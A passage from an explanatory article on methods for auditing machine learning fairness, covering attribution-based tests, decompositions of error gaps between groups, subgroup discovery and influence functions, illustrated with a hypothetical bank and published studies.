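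They then trained XGBoost models on four prediction tasks from the American Community Survey and compared pairs of racial groups. This table compares the inspector's AUC with that of a classifier given only the model's predictions. The last column shows the Wasserstein distance, the average amount one group's predictions would have to move to match the other's.

| Prediction task | Groups | AUC from attributions | AUC from predictions | Distance between predictions |
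|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Asian, other | 0.794 | 0.709 | 0.256 |
| High income | White, Black | 0.613 | 0.570 | 0.080 |
| Employment | Other, Black | 0.744 | 0.524 | 0.036 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | Asian, Black | 0.677 | 0.502 | 0.010 |
| Same address a year ago | Asian, mixed | 0.753 | 0.511 | 0.014 |

In the last two rows, the groups can be told apart by their attributions but hardly by their predictions. When the researchers assigned people to groups at random on the income task, the AUC was 0.501, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

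A higher AUC from attributions is to be expected, though. An inspector can add up the attributions to recover the prediction, so the best inspector does at least as well as the best classifier that sees only predictions. With a dozen features, two racial groups will also nearly always differ on something that the model uses.

The AUC also measures how easy it is to tell the groups apart, not how much the difference affects scores. In a linear model, a feature's attributions are proportional to its coefficient $\beta_i$. If the bank cut $\beta_i$ to a hundredth of its value, a logistic inspector could multiply its own coefficient by 100 and get the same AUC. A feature that barely moves anyone's score can therefore produce as high an AUC as one that decides most applications, as long as its coefficient isn't zero.

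The inspector's coefficients need similar care. In the case that Mougan and colleagues work out, with a linear model and independent features, the inspector's coefficient for feature $i$ is approximately

$$\psi_i\approx\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(X_i,G)}{\beta_i\operatorname{Var}(X_i)}.$$

The coefficient is zero for a feature that does not differ between the groups, which makes it good for ruling out features. But $\beta_i$ is in the denominator, so the coefficient grows as the model relies less on the feature. On the census income task, it identified education, but not weekly working hours, as a source of unequal treatment. A bank with such a result should also look at each feature's contribution in score units.

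### Searching for subgroups

So far, the groups have been given in advance. Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, search for groups in which a feature contributes unusually much or unusually little. The average feature importance disparity of feature $j$ in a subgroup $g$ is

$$\left|\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{x\in g}\phi_j(x)-\frac1n\sum_{x}\phi_j(x)\right|,$$

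the distance between the feature's mean attribution in the subgroup and its mean over all $n$ people. If the subgroup makes up a share $p$ of the population, this equals $1-p$ times the absolute difference in mean attribution between the subgroup and everyone else. It is thus a rescaled version of Lundberg's difference, and it shares the same blindness to attributions that differ in spread but not in mean.

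Searching for these subgroups is hard because their number grows exponentially with the number of protected attributes. Chang and colleagues consider subgroups made up of everyone whose weighted sum of attributes such as race, sex and age is above a cutoff. For a given feature and a permitted size, such as 5% to 10% of the population, their algorithm fits a regression that predicts attributions from the protected attributes and selects the people with high predicted values. If the subgroup is too large or too small, the algorithm adjusts a penalty on membership and tries again. A second run looks for subgroups with low attributions. They prove that the method finds a disparity close to the largest possible if it solves each selection step perfectly, but the regression only approximates this. Because such a wide search will also find chance differences, they report disparities on held-out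 data.

Combining attributes revealed larger disparities than looking at one at a time in about half of the comparisons, and the results were similar in the rest.

One of their case studies uses a random forest trained on COMPAS data to predict reoffending within two years. The search found a subgroup of about 9% of the training set, largely African-American and Native American men, for whom the number of prior convictions mattered substantially more than overall. The model was about 1% less accurate for this subgroup, and its false positive rate was about 1% higher. Training a separate model for the subgroup reduced the false positive rate by 7.5%, increased accuracy by 7%, and more than halved the disparity in the attribution of prior convictions. Dropping prior convictions from the original model moderately reduced the fairness disparity but noticeably hurt performance.

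The improvement from the separate model was much larger than the original gap in accuracy, so the disparity in attribution pointed to a group that the shared model served less well than it could have. Prior convictions may not be the reason, since a separate model can use every feature differently. The remedy is also hard to reconcile with equal treatment, because a defendant's race and sex now determine which formula a court applies.

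"Mattered more" is also ambiguous here. A feature's mean attribution can be higher in a subgroup because the feature is more predictive there or because members of the subgroup have higher values of it. Chang and colleagues motivate their method with a difference in predictiveness, using an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. Suppose schools steer bright students toward finance in the majority and toward mathematics in a minority. A model that selects finance students will then identify the bright students in the majority but miss those in the minority.

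One of their simulations shows that mean attributions are not well suited to detecting this. They gave one input 50 times its usual effect on the outcome for older Hispanic people, about 13% of the simulated population. The search did reasonably well, finding a subgroup that included 64% of them, but the largest disparities were for Hispanic ethnicity, at 27.1, and age, at 10.6. The input whose effect they had changed came third, at 1.8. Its values were above average about as often as below average in the affected group, so its positive and negative attributions mostly canceled.

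Chang and colleagues also fit a linear regression to the subgroup alone and compare each coefficient with its value in the whole dataset, which comes closer to Dwork's example. However, such coefficients are unstable in small groups. In a dataset of 395 students, one coefficient changed from 21.7 to −4.0 in a subgroup of 3%, or about a dozen people.

### Legitimate differences in inputs

The main objection to all these methods is that groups can have different attributions simply because their members have different incomes, histories or qualifications. With interventional filling and a common baseline, attributions depend only on the model and the person's recorded features. If the model doesn't receive the protected attribute, two people with identical records get identical attributions, even if they belong to different groups. Any difference between the groups' attributions must then come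 from their inputs. For a linear model, equal treatment holds exactly when the features the model uses are jointly independent of the group, so it depends on the applicants as much as on the model.

A procedure that most people would call equal treatment can therefore fail this definition. Mougan and colleagues illustrate their ideal with blind peer review, in which reviewers judge each paper on quality without knowing the author's country. But if papers from one country were better on average, the attributions to quality would differ by country, and a perfectly blind reviewer would fail the test.

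One reply is that the inputs may be proxies or may themselves result from discrimination. Chang and colleagues suggest, for instance, that differences in policing could have distorted the prior conviction records of the subgroup they found. Ferrara (2026), who co-wrote the equal treatment paper, gives another reply in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that when a model favors a group on one feature and penalizes it on another, people still face biased decision logic even if the two effects cancel.

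But the same thesis criticizes demographic parity for flagging gaps that arise from legitimate features, such as education. Equal treatment is stricter than demographic parity, so it flags all of those gaps and more. Education was also the feature that stood out on the census income task. That is a problem only if education is an unfair basis for the decision, which the inspector cannot determine. Chang and colleagues more cautiously describe the disparities they find as leads for an investigation rather than proof of bias.

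Some researchers have responded by comparing only people who are alike in some respect. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) requires explanations to be consistent across groups among people with the same true label. A bank, for example, would compare people who would repay with one another. This allows for groups that repay at different rates, but it can still penalize legitimate differences. If everyone with a positive score in the income and history example would repay, those in A would get their scores from income and those in B from history, so the model would fail the requirement.

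*Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) matches similar people across the two groups and tests whether their attributions come from the same distribution. The closer its measure is to 1, the fairer the process. Unlike equal treatment, passing this test does not imply demographic parity, because a model can treat matched people alike while the groups as a whole have different inputs. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), experiments on eight real datasets showed that a model can have fair outcomes but an unfair process, or the reverse.

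Matching has the opposite weakness. If the matched people have identical records and the model does not receive the protected attribute, their attributions are identical, so the model passes even if it relies heavily on postcode as a proxy for race. To expose that reliance, the bank would have to match applicants on income and repayment history but not on postcode, which means treating the first two as legitimate grounds for a difference and postcode as suspect.

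## Why a model makes more errors in one group

A model can make more errors in one group for two broad reasons. The group may contain more of the cases that the model often gets wrong, or the same inputs may be associated with different outcomes in the two groups. If applicants in B have shorter credit histories, for example, the bank may need other information about them, but it needs a different model if a short history is associated with different outcomes in B than in A.

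### Mix and rates

Suppose the bank sorts its applicants into easy and hard cases.

| | Share of easy cases | Error on easy cases | Share of hard cases | Error on hard cases | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 5% | 20% | 20% | 8.0% |
| Group B | 50% | 5% | 50% | 30% | 17.5% |

The gap is 9.5 points. With B's mix of cases and A's error rates, the overall error would be 12.5%, so changing the mix first adds 4.5 points and then changing the rates adds 5.0. With A's mix and B's rates, the overall error would be 10%, so changing the rates first adds 2.0 points and then changing the mix adds 7.5. The split depends on the order because a higher error rate on hard cases adds more errors when there are more hard cases. A Shapley value with the two changes as players averages the two orders, attributing 6.0 points to the mix and 3.5 to the rates.

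The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published this calculation in 1955, for questions such as how much of the difference between two populations' death rates comes from their ages. With $s_k$ for the share of cases in category $k$ and $e_k$ for the error rate in it, her formula is

$$e^B-e^A=\sum_k\frac{e_k^A+e_k^B}{2}\,(s_k^B-s_k^A)+\sum_k\frac{s_k^A+s_k^B}{2}\,(e_k^B-e_k^A).$$

The first sum is 0.3 × (25 − 5) = 6.0 and the second is 0.35 × 10 = 3.5, the same as the Shapley values. Kitagawa also had a version that lists the interaction separately, which here would give 4.5 for the mix, 2.0 for the rates and 3.0 for their interaction. As Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) point out in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, the method needs only shares and rates, so an auditor can use it without individual records.

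The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, who did not know of Kitagawa's paper, each published a regression version in 1973 to explain wage gaps. For a model's errors, it assumes that the expected loss is a linear function of the features, with coefficients $\beta_A$ in one group and $\beta_B$ in the other. The gap in average loss is then

$$\beta_A^\top\bigl(\mathbb{E}[X\mid B]-\mathbb{E}[X\mid A]\bigr)+(\beta_B-\beta_A)^\top\,\mathbb{E}[X\mid B].$$

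Economists call the first term explained and the second unexplained. Oaxaca read the unexplained part of the wage gap between men and women as an estimate of discrimination. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a study of ethnic and gender gaps in Britain, notes that this part also contains the effect of anything missing from the data. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that the regression method gives the same numbers as Kitagawa's if the outcome is yes-or-no, every feature is categorical, and the analyst fits ordinary least squares and averages the two groups' coefficients.

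Both terms are sums over features. Each feature's share of the first term can be read off directly, but its share of the second depends on where the feature's scale starts. Suppose each year of age adds 0.1 points to the expected error in A and 0.2 in B, and the mean age in B is 40. Age then contributes (0.2 − 0.1) × 40 = 4 points to the unexplained part. If the bank records age as years over 18, age contributes only 0.1 × 22 = 2.2 points, and the other 1.8 move to the intercept's share.

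A feature may predict errors well but contribute nothing to the part of the error gap that comes from differences in group composition. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual that extends these methods to any number of factors, gives a parallel example. Race may strongly predict whether a person is poor, while a change in racial composition explains little of the change in the poverty rate between two years.

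The division between mix and rates also depends on how finely the analyst sorts the cases. Suppose the hard cases are of two kinds, with error rates of 15% and 35% in both groups. If three-quarters of A's hard cases are of the first kind and three-quarters of B's are of the second, the average error rates are 20% for A and 30% for B, as in the table. With these finer categories, the mix accounts for all 9.5 points. If the model doesn't receive the protected attribute, people with identical inputs get identical predictions, so once the categories are as fine as the inputs, any remaining difference in rates must come from a difference between the groups in how inputs relate to outcomes.

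### Dividing each part among variables

Real models have too many inputs for us to sort people into such fine categories, and their expected loss is rarely linear. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) address both problems in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*. They compare a model's performance on two datasets, but their formulas also apply to two groups.

The method first splits the variables into baseline variables $W$, such as age and sex, and the remaining inputs $Z$, such as diagnoses. Let $L_{BAA}$ be the average loss if $W$ is distributed as in group B, while $Z$ given $W$, and the outcome given both, follow group A. The gap is then

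$$L_{BBB}-L_{AAA}=\underbrace{(L_{BAA}-L_{AAA})}_{\text{baseline variables}}+\underbrace{(L_{BBA}-L_{BAA})}_{\text{other inputs}}+\underbrace{(L_{BBB}-L_{BBA})}_{\text{outcomes}}.$$

The first two terms make up the mix, and the third captures the difference in how inputs relate to outcomes. These aggregate terms follow a single order, with the mix first, so in the bank's example they would be 4.5 and 5.0 rather than the Shapley average.

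The second step divides the last two terms among individual variables. This requires defining a partial shift, in which only a subset $S$ of the variables changes from A's pattern to B's. For the inputs, Feng and colleagues draw the variables in $S$ from their distribution in group B, then draw the others given those values as in group A. This amounts to guessing that the variables in $S$ causally precede the others.

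The probability of an outcome may depend on $W$, on the variables in $S$, and on the risk that a person with the same inputs would have in group A. A's risk is needed because, if outcomes depended only on $W$ and $S$, the partial shift would change the predicted risk even when the relation between inputs and outcomes was the same in both groups.

Since a partial shift is only a guess, the method scores how well it reproduces the full one. Let $\Delta(W)$ be the change in expected loss for people with baseline values $W$ when all of $Z$ shifts, and $\Delta_S(W)$ the change when only $S$ does. The value of $S$ is

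$$v(S)=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\Delta_S(W)-\Delta(W))^2\mid B\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta(W)^2\mid B\bigr]},$$

which resembles the $R^2$ of a regression. Suppose the full shift raises the error rate by 10 points for younger people and 2 points for older people, and B has equal numbers of each. A partial shift that raises it by 8 and 2 points scores 1 − 4/104 ≈ 0.96. One that raises it by 6 points for everybody gets the average exactly right but scores only 1 − 32/104 ≈ 0.69, because it puts the errors in the wrong places. Shapley's formula then turns the values of all the subsets into one number per variable. For outcomes, there is an analogous score that compares people with the same $W$ and $Z$.

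A simulation by Feng and colleagues shows why explaining the change in average performance isn't enough. They altered the distribution of one variable, which affected a second. Only the $R^2$ score ranked the altered variable first. Three other methods, including one that attributes the change in average performance to partial shifts, ranked the second variable higher.

In another simulation, the outcome followed a logistic regression whose coefficients differed between the two datasets. One variable's coefficient fell from 2 to 0.8, and another's fell from 0.4 to −0.4. A method that compares coefficients ranked the first variable highest, whereas the new method ranked the second above it. This is probably because A's risk already reflects mostly the first variable, so recalibrating that risk captures much of the change in that variable's coefficient. The researchers then updated the original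 model using each method's top variables. The new method's choices gave the best performance whether they used one, two or three variables.

These importances are shares of variation, not amounts of loss like SAGE values, and they do not show whether a variable widened or narrowed the gap. If the full shift raised errors by 5 points for younger people and lowered them by 5 points for older people, it would contribute nothing to the gap, but the variables' importances would still add up to 100%. A reader therefore also needs the aggregate term. The baseline term has no such breakdown, because the score uses the baseline variables to define the strata. In a later version of the same paper, Singh, Xia and colleagues also warn that a variable's importance is relative to the other variables in the analysis.

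### Plug-in and debiased estimates

Terms such as $L_{BAA}$ describe populations that don't exist, so an analyst has to estimate these terms. The simplest approach is to train a machine learning model $\hat\mu$ to predict the loss in group A from $W$, then average its predictions over group B. This plug-in estimate can be badly off even when the predictions are right on average in A.

In the bank's example, $L$ with B's mix and A's rates is 12.5%. The true error rates in A are 5% for easy cases and 20% for hard ones. Flexible models tend to smooth the data, so $\hat\mu$ might predict 6% and 16% instead. Its average over A would still be correct, at 8%, but its average over B's mix would be 11% instead of 12.5%.

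The width of a standard confidence interval around the plug-in estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the sample size $n$ grows, but the bias from smoothing usually shrinks more slowly. With more data, the interval can therefore narrow around the wrong value, and a nominal 90% interval may contain the true value much less than 90% of the time.

Debiasing corrects the estimate with the prediction errors that $\hat\mu$ makes on A's cases:

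$$\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i\in B}\hat\mu(W_i)+\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i\in A}\hat\pi(W_i)\,\bigl[\ell_i-\hat\mu(W_i)\bigr].$$

The weight $\hat\pi(W)$ estimates how common a value of $W$ is in B relative to A. For the bank, it is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for easy cases and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for hard ones. The average prediction error is −1 point on easy cases and +4 on hard cases, so the correction is 0.8 × 0.625 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2.5 × 4 = 1.5 points. Adding it to 11% gives the correct answer, 12.5%.

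If the weights are slightly wrong too, the remaining bias is roughly the product of the two errors. Each error can shrink as slowly as about $n^{-1/4}$, and the product will still vanish fast enough for the interval to be valid. The analyst must also fit $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\pi$ on one part of the data and compute the estimate on another, because overfitting would otherwise make the prediction errors look too small.

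The importance scores for outcomes compare people with exactly the same risk in group A, and this exact matching makes the usual derivation of the correction fail. Feng and colleagues solve this by rounding the risk into 20 bins, which introduces a small approximation.

On simulated data with four normally distributed variables, the coverage of the debiased 90% intervals approached 90% as the sample grew, while that of the plug-in intervals did not. This was a fairly easy test, because a logistic regression generated the outcomes and the procedure could choose logistic regression when it fitted its models. Debiasing also cannot make up for missing overlap between A and B. If B contains kinds of cases that never occur in A, no weighting of A's data can show how A's relation between inputs and outcomes would apply to them.

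### Hospital patients and insurance coverage

Feng and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. The model was trained on data from 18,873 general patients at a large safety-net hospital. Its accuracy was 70% on general patients but 53% on those with heart failure. Most of the drop came from differences in how the input variables were distributed in the two groups. Nearly every variable's average differed significantly between the groups, so comparing averages did little to show which variables contributed most to the drop. The decomposition singled out two of the 16 diagnosis variables, one for drug-induced or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission.

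Clinicians at the hospital found this plausible. Substance use is a major cause of heart failure there, and more than 80% of its heart failure patients report current or past use. The confidence intervals were too wide to establish which of the two diagnoses mattered more.

The second study applied a model trained on census data from Nebraska to Louisiana. The model predicts whether a person has public health insurance. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 66%, mainly because the relationship between the inputs and public coverage differed between the two states. Income contributed most to this difference. The researchers suggest that the cost of living may be responsible. Different state rules on who qualifies for public insurance would produce the same pattern, and the decomposition cannot distinguish between these explanations.

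They also updated the insurance model using either the top variables from their own method or those from a random forest trained to predict errors. The two sets of updated models performed almost identically, with differences in AUC from −0.002 to 0.007 depending on the number of variables. The difference was clearly above zero in three of eight comparisons. A developer who only wants to repair a model may do nearly as well with the simpler random forest ranking.

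### Finding who has the extra errors

An average gap can hide large differences within a group. The same team's next method, SHIFT, looks for subgroups with an unacceptable rise in errors. Singh, Xia and colleagues describe it in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (ICML 2025).

The analyst sets a minimum subgroup size and the largest tolerable rise in loss. The procedure then uses part of the data to predict whose loss rises by more than this limit, and tests on the rest whether the people it selected exceed it. It runs this test separately for a change in the mix of inputs and for a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, since the two can affect different people.

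If a test finds such a subgroup, a second stage looks for a small set of variables whose partial shift would explain the rise in every sufficiently large subgroup. Its null hypothesis is that a candidate set explains the rise, and it keeps every set that the test does not reject. An analyst with little data will therefore get many possible explanations, some of them kept only because the test was too weak to reject them.

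In simulations, Singh and colleagues changed the data for a single subgroup. SHIFT detected a change in outcomes in 56% of runs, compared with 26% and 6% for two standard tests for differences between distributions. It detected a change in inputs in 94% of runs, compared with 0% and 46% for the same two tests. These rates are rough, since each comes from 25 simulated datasets.

The most persuasive evidence that SHIFT can find a real fault comes from its developers' own study of hospital readmissions. A model from an academic hospital was about 6% less accurate at a safety-net hospital, and 15% less accurate for a subgroup that made up 42% of the patients there. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency department visits as an explanation for both kinds of change. The researchers checked the records and found that the two hospitals had extracted this variable differently. After they corrected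 it, the mix of inputs no longer produced a significant drop in any subgroup.

On the Nebraska and Louisiana data, the researchers used SHIFT to decide which people and variables an update should cover. This targeted update raised the AUC from 69.2 to 74.8, on a scale of 0 to 100. Retraining for everyone on all variables raised it to 73.0, and the two confidence intervals overlap. Full retraining did harm in one small subgroup, where the AUC was 41.8, compared with 66.4 after the targeted update. But the researchers picked that subgroup because full retraining had failed there, so the comparison favors their method.

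### Unequal errors from the best possible model

Even the best possible model can have a higher error rate for one group than for another. Suppose 95% of applicants with one kind of record repay their loans, compared with 70% of applicants with a second kind, and nothing else in the data helps predict who will repay. A bank makes the fewest errors by predicting that everyone will repay, which is wrong for 5% of the first kind and 30% of the second. A group with a larger share of applicants of the second kind will therefore have a higher error rate.

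Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) analyze this problem in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. A disaggregated evaluation reports a model's performance separately for each group. The researchers use causal graphs to describe several ways groups can differ, and find that optimal prediction does not guarantee equal performance in any of them. They can establish which variable accounts for the performance gap, meaning that the gap disappears if the groups have the same distribution of that variable.

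| How the groups differ | Best model without the protected attribute | Best model with the protected attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Different inputs, but the same outcomes for the same inputs | Inputs or score | Inputs or score |
| One outcome is more common in one group, but people with the same outcome have similar inputs | Outcome | Score |
| Different outcomes for the same inputs, in other ways | None of these | Score |

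The score accounts for the gap in the last column because the best model for each group is calibrated. Among people with a score of 0.7, 70% repay in both groups, so the groups' error rates can differ only if their scores are distributed differently. A model without the protected attribute is no longer calibrated for each group if the same inputs go with different outcomes in the two groups, unless the inputs reveal a person's group.

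To apply this, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population to match a group on the inputs, the outcome or the score, then compare the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on the group. In the bank's example, with groups of equal size, reweighting the population to B's mix of easy and hard cases gives an error rate of 16.1%, which is 1.4 points below B's 17.5%. If only A's applicants were reweighted to that mix, the difference would be 5.0 points. The difference is smaller with the whole population because that population includes B, so the statistic works better as a test of whether any difference remains than as a measure of its size.

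A gap may be avoidable even when the test shows that the mix of inputs accounts for it. Suppose the same inputs lead to the same outcomes in both groups, but the bank's model handles one input profile that is common in B badly, perhaps because the training data contained few people with that profile. The model makes the same mistakes on the few people in A who have the profile, so the gap disappears after reweighting on inputs, just as it would for the best possible model. A better model could still have prevented many of B's errors.

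The analysis also assumes that the data represent the people the bank will use the model on, and that the recorded outcomes are correct. For example, if the bank knows only whether approved applicants repaid, and past approvals depended on information missing from the files, both the ordinary and the reweighted comparisons may be invalid for applicants as a whole.

Pfohl and colleagues used US census data to compare racial and ethnic groups on two prediction tasks. When the model predicted public health insurance coverage, adding race and ethnicity as inputs improved performance for nearly all groups, and differences in the other inputs did not generally explain the performance gaps. When it predicted income, adding race and ethnicity helped less, and differences in the other inputs explained more of the gaps. For the insurance task, a developer could reasonably look for missing variables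 before concluding that the groups need separate models.

### Bias and variance in the errors

Two groups can have the same average loss but different kinds of errors. A model that grades essays might mark every non-native speaker's essay slightly too low, or grade some accurately and others almost at random. Debelak (2026) calls the first a difference in bias and the second a difference in variance. His FAccT paper, *FairTree*, adapts a method from educational testing to tell them apart.

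For a feature such as age, the main version of FairTree orders people from youngest to oldest and keeps a running total of the prediction errors, after subtracting their overall mean. If the average error does not depend on age, the total stays near zero. A long drift in one direction indicates bias, and the point farthest from zero marks the age at which to split the sample. A second running total, of squared errors, detects changes in variance. FairTree can repeat the procedure within each part of the sample, producing a tree of subgroups.

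Debelak compared this version with one that shuffles group membership at random, and with SliceLine, an existing tool for finding subgroups with high loss. In each simulated dataset, only one of five features affected the average error. These are the rates at which each method reported a difference in samples of 500:

| True difference in average error | FairTree, running total | FairTree, shuffling | SliceLine, adjusted |
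|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 4.0% | 25.6% |
| 0.15 | 65.0% | 5.0% | 28.2% |
| 0.20 | 93.5% | 9.0% | 33.9% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 35.0% | 65.6% |

SliceLine found nothing at its default setting. The running total also worked less well for small groups. With a difference of 0.25, it succeeded in 91% of samples when the affected group had 100 members out of 500, but in only 32% when the group had 50.

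FairTree cannot reliably separate a cause from its correlates. In one simulation, the model penalized essays on a certain topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. FairTree always found a difference but identified the topic as the source in only 66% of samples.

Debelak also tested FairTree on Adult, after adding 0.35 to the predictions for everyone under 25 and random noise to the predictions for people who worked more than 55 hours a week. The method detected both faults. The shuffling version classified both correctly, but the running-total version classified each as a mixture of bias and variance. When Debelak grouped ages into decades, FairTree put the break at 35 instead of 25.

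He interprets higher variance as a sign that the model has not learned a group's features well enough, and recommends collecting more data. This may be a mistake for yes-or-no outcomes. If a person has a probability $p$ of repaying and the model predicts exactly $p$, the error still has variance $p(1-p)$. That is 0.0475 for someone with a 95% chance and 0.21 for someone with a 70% chance. A group with less certain outcomes will show higher variance even under the best possible model, and more training data of the same kind won't reduce it.

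### Groups without labels

All of these methods search among recorded variables, but in medical images, the features that matter for errors are often not recorded. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, studied a model that detects an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They clustered the images into 15 groups using the model's predictions and a general-purpose image model's representation of each X-ray, then measured performance in each group. The dataset had 223,228 images, about a tenth of which served as the test set.

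| | Groups from patient and image records | Discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 to 0.94 | 0.61 to 0.92 |
| Sensitivity (true positive rate) | 0.39 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.98 |
| Share of images with an enlarged heart | 10% to 24% | 8% to 61% |

The discovered groups differ much more, partly because of how the researchers formed them. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the model predicted an enlarged heart for almost everyone. It correctly identified 98% of patients who had the condition but only 2% of those who did not. When a model predicts a condition for everyone in a group, its accuracy equals the share who have it, which was 61% here. This group shows that many of the model's positive predictions are wrong, but it does not identify a kind of patient for whom the model works badly.

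Other groups are easier to interpret. The strongest associations were with how the hospital took the image, such as from the front or the side, and with devices visible in it. In one group, made up largely of men with a high body mass index, the model detected only 10% of enlarged hearts, although its overall accuracy was 0.88 for men and 0.87 for women. The records did not explain every difference, since sensitivity differed by 24 percentage points between two groups with similar profiles.

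The researchers noticed that one low-performing group contained many images of patients with pacemakers. They retrained the model to reduce error in the worst-performing group, using membership in that group as a substitute for pacemaker labels. On images with pacemakers, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The researchers suggest that the original model performed worse because it relied on pacemakers as a cue, but they acknowledge that their analysis does not establish what caused the gaps.

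## The influence of one training example on a disparity

A bank can explain the gap in approval rates between groups through the model's inputs or the mix of people who apply. To find out which past loan files in the training data produced the gap, it needs influence functions with the disparity as the target function.

Let $M_g(\theta)$ be the mean over the test applicants in group $g$ of something smooth, such as the score, and let $F=M_A-M_B$. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so the influence formula splits in two:

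$$\mathcal{I}_F(z)=\frac1n\,(\nabla M_A-\nabla M_B)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)=\mathcal{I}_{M_A}(z)-\mathcal{I}_{M_B}(z).$$

Each term on the right is $z$'s average influence on the scores in one group. Suppose removing a file would raise A's mean score by 0.004 and lower B's by 0.001. The file's influence on the gap is then 0.004 − (−0.001) = 0.005. If A is ahead, removing the file would widen the gap, so the file helps narrow it. Removing a file with influences of +0.006 on A and +0.001 on B would have the same effect on the gap, but would raise both groups' mean scores. The bank should therefore look at the two averages as well as their difference.

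A very simple model shows where such numbers come from. Suppose the only input is whether an applicant has a long credit history, and the model's score is the share of past borrowers with the same kind of history who repaid. In A, 80% of applicants have a long history, compared with 50% in B. The gap in mean score is then 0.3 times the difference between the two possible scores. The training data contain 50 borrowers with a long history, 40 of whom repaid, so their score is 0.8. For one of the ten who defaulted, with half the squared error as the loss, the training gradient is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, and the influence on the gap is

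$$\frac{0.3\times0.8}{50}=0.0048.$$

Retraining without that borrower raises the score to 40/49 ≈ 0.816 and widens the gap by 0.0049. The file matters because the groups differ in credit history, the model fits the file badly, and only 49 other files contribute to the score. The calculation doesn't use the borrower's group. If the model doesn't use the protected attribute, the bank needs to know the groups of its test applicants but not those of its past borrowers.

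### Smooth surrogates for yes-or-no decisions

Very small changes to a model's parameters almost never change its approval rate, so nearly every file would have an estimated influence of zero on that rate. The usual smooth substitute is the average predicted probability. *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) uses it for the demographic parity difference and, by averaging separately over people with each true label, for gaps in true and false positive rates. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics* (Adebayo, Hall and colleagues, 2023) also uses it for error rates, defining the false positive rate as the average predicted probability among people with a negative label.

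In *On the Cause of Unfairness*, Yao and Liu (2023) average the log-odds instead. This gives a lot of weight to people whose decisions are not in doubt, because their log-odds can change a lot while their probabilities barely move.

A surrogate can move in the opposite direction from the metric. Suppose the bank approves scores of 0.5 or more, and group B has three applicants with a score of 0.70 and one with 0.51. Removing one file from the training data raises the first three scores to 0.75 and lowers the fourth to 0.49. B's mean score rises by about 0.03, so B appears to be catching up by the surrogate, but its approval rate falls from 100% to 75%. A steep S-shaped curve centered on the threshold would follow the decisions more closely, but nearly all of the gradient would then come from a few people near the threshold, and the estimate would hold only for very small changes.

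It is safer to use the surrogate only for ranking the files, and to count actual decisions before acting on the ranking.

### Influence of the evaluated population

"Influence function" also has another meaning in research on fairness. Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019), in *Repairing without Retraining*, keep the model fixed and calculate how a disparity responds to a small change in the population on which the bank evaluates it. With $P$ for the distribution of inputs in the disadvantaged group, and $\delta_x$ for a population in which everyone has inputs $x$, they define

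$$\psi(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\frac{F\bigl((1-\epsilon)P+\epsilon\,\delta_x\bigr)-F(P)}{\epsilon}.$$

For the demographic parity difference, with B as the disadvantaged group, this has a simple closed form:

$$\psi(x)=r_B-h(x),$$

where $r_B$ is B's approval rate and $h(x)$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. In the original table of 200 applicants, $r_B$ is 0.30, so $\psi$ is −0.70 for everyone the bank approves in B and +0.30 for everyone it refuses. Adding one approved person to the 100 in B changes the gap by −0.70/101, or about −0.007. Counting gives the same answer, since 31/101 is about 0.307.

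This calculation changes who is in the population but not the model's decisions, so it needs no Hessian, training data or surrogate. However, it does not explain why the model refused an applicant. A refused applicant in B adds to the gap whether the refusal came from a mislabeled loan file or a sound assessment of risk.

Wang and colleagues use $\psi$ to search for a distribution of inputs that would eliminate the disparity, by repeatedly shifting weight toward people with negative values. They then adjust the disadvantaged group's inputs to match that distribution before passing them to the model. Matching the other group's distribution instead can widen the disparity. In one of their examples, this increased the gap in false positive rates from 25.1 to 43.6 percentage points, because the same inputs went with different outcomes in the two groups. A third distribution brought the gap to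 zero.

### Documents behind biased word embeddings

*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2018) was an early use of training influence on a bias metric, and traced gender bias to individual documents. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The paper studied GloVe, an embedding method that learns these vectors from counts of how often words occur near each other.

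Their metric was the Word Embedding Association Test. For each word $c$, let $g(c)$ be its average similarity to male words such as "he" and "brother" minus its average similarity to female words. With $S$ for a set of words such as "algebra" and $T$ for a set such as "poetry", the bias is

$$\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{s\in S}g(s)-\operatorname{mean}_{t\in T}g(t)}{\operatorname{std}_{c\in S\cup T}g(c)}.$$

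This is an association between words, not a difference in outcomes between groups of people, but it is a smooth function of the vectors, so it needs no surrogate.

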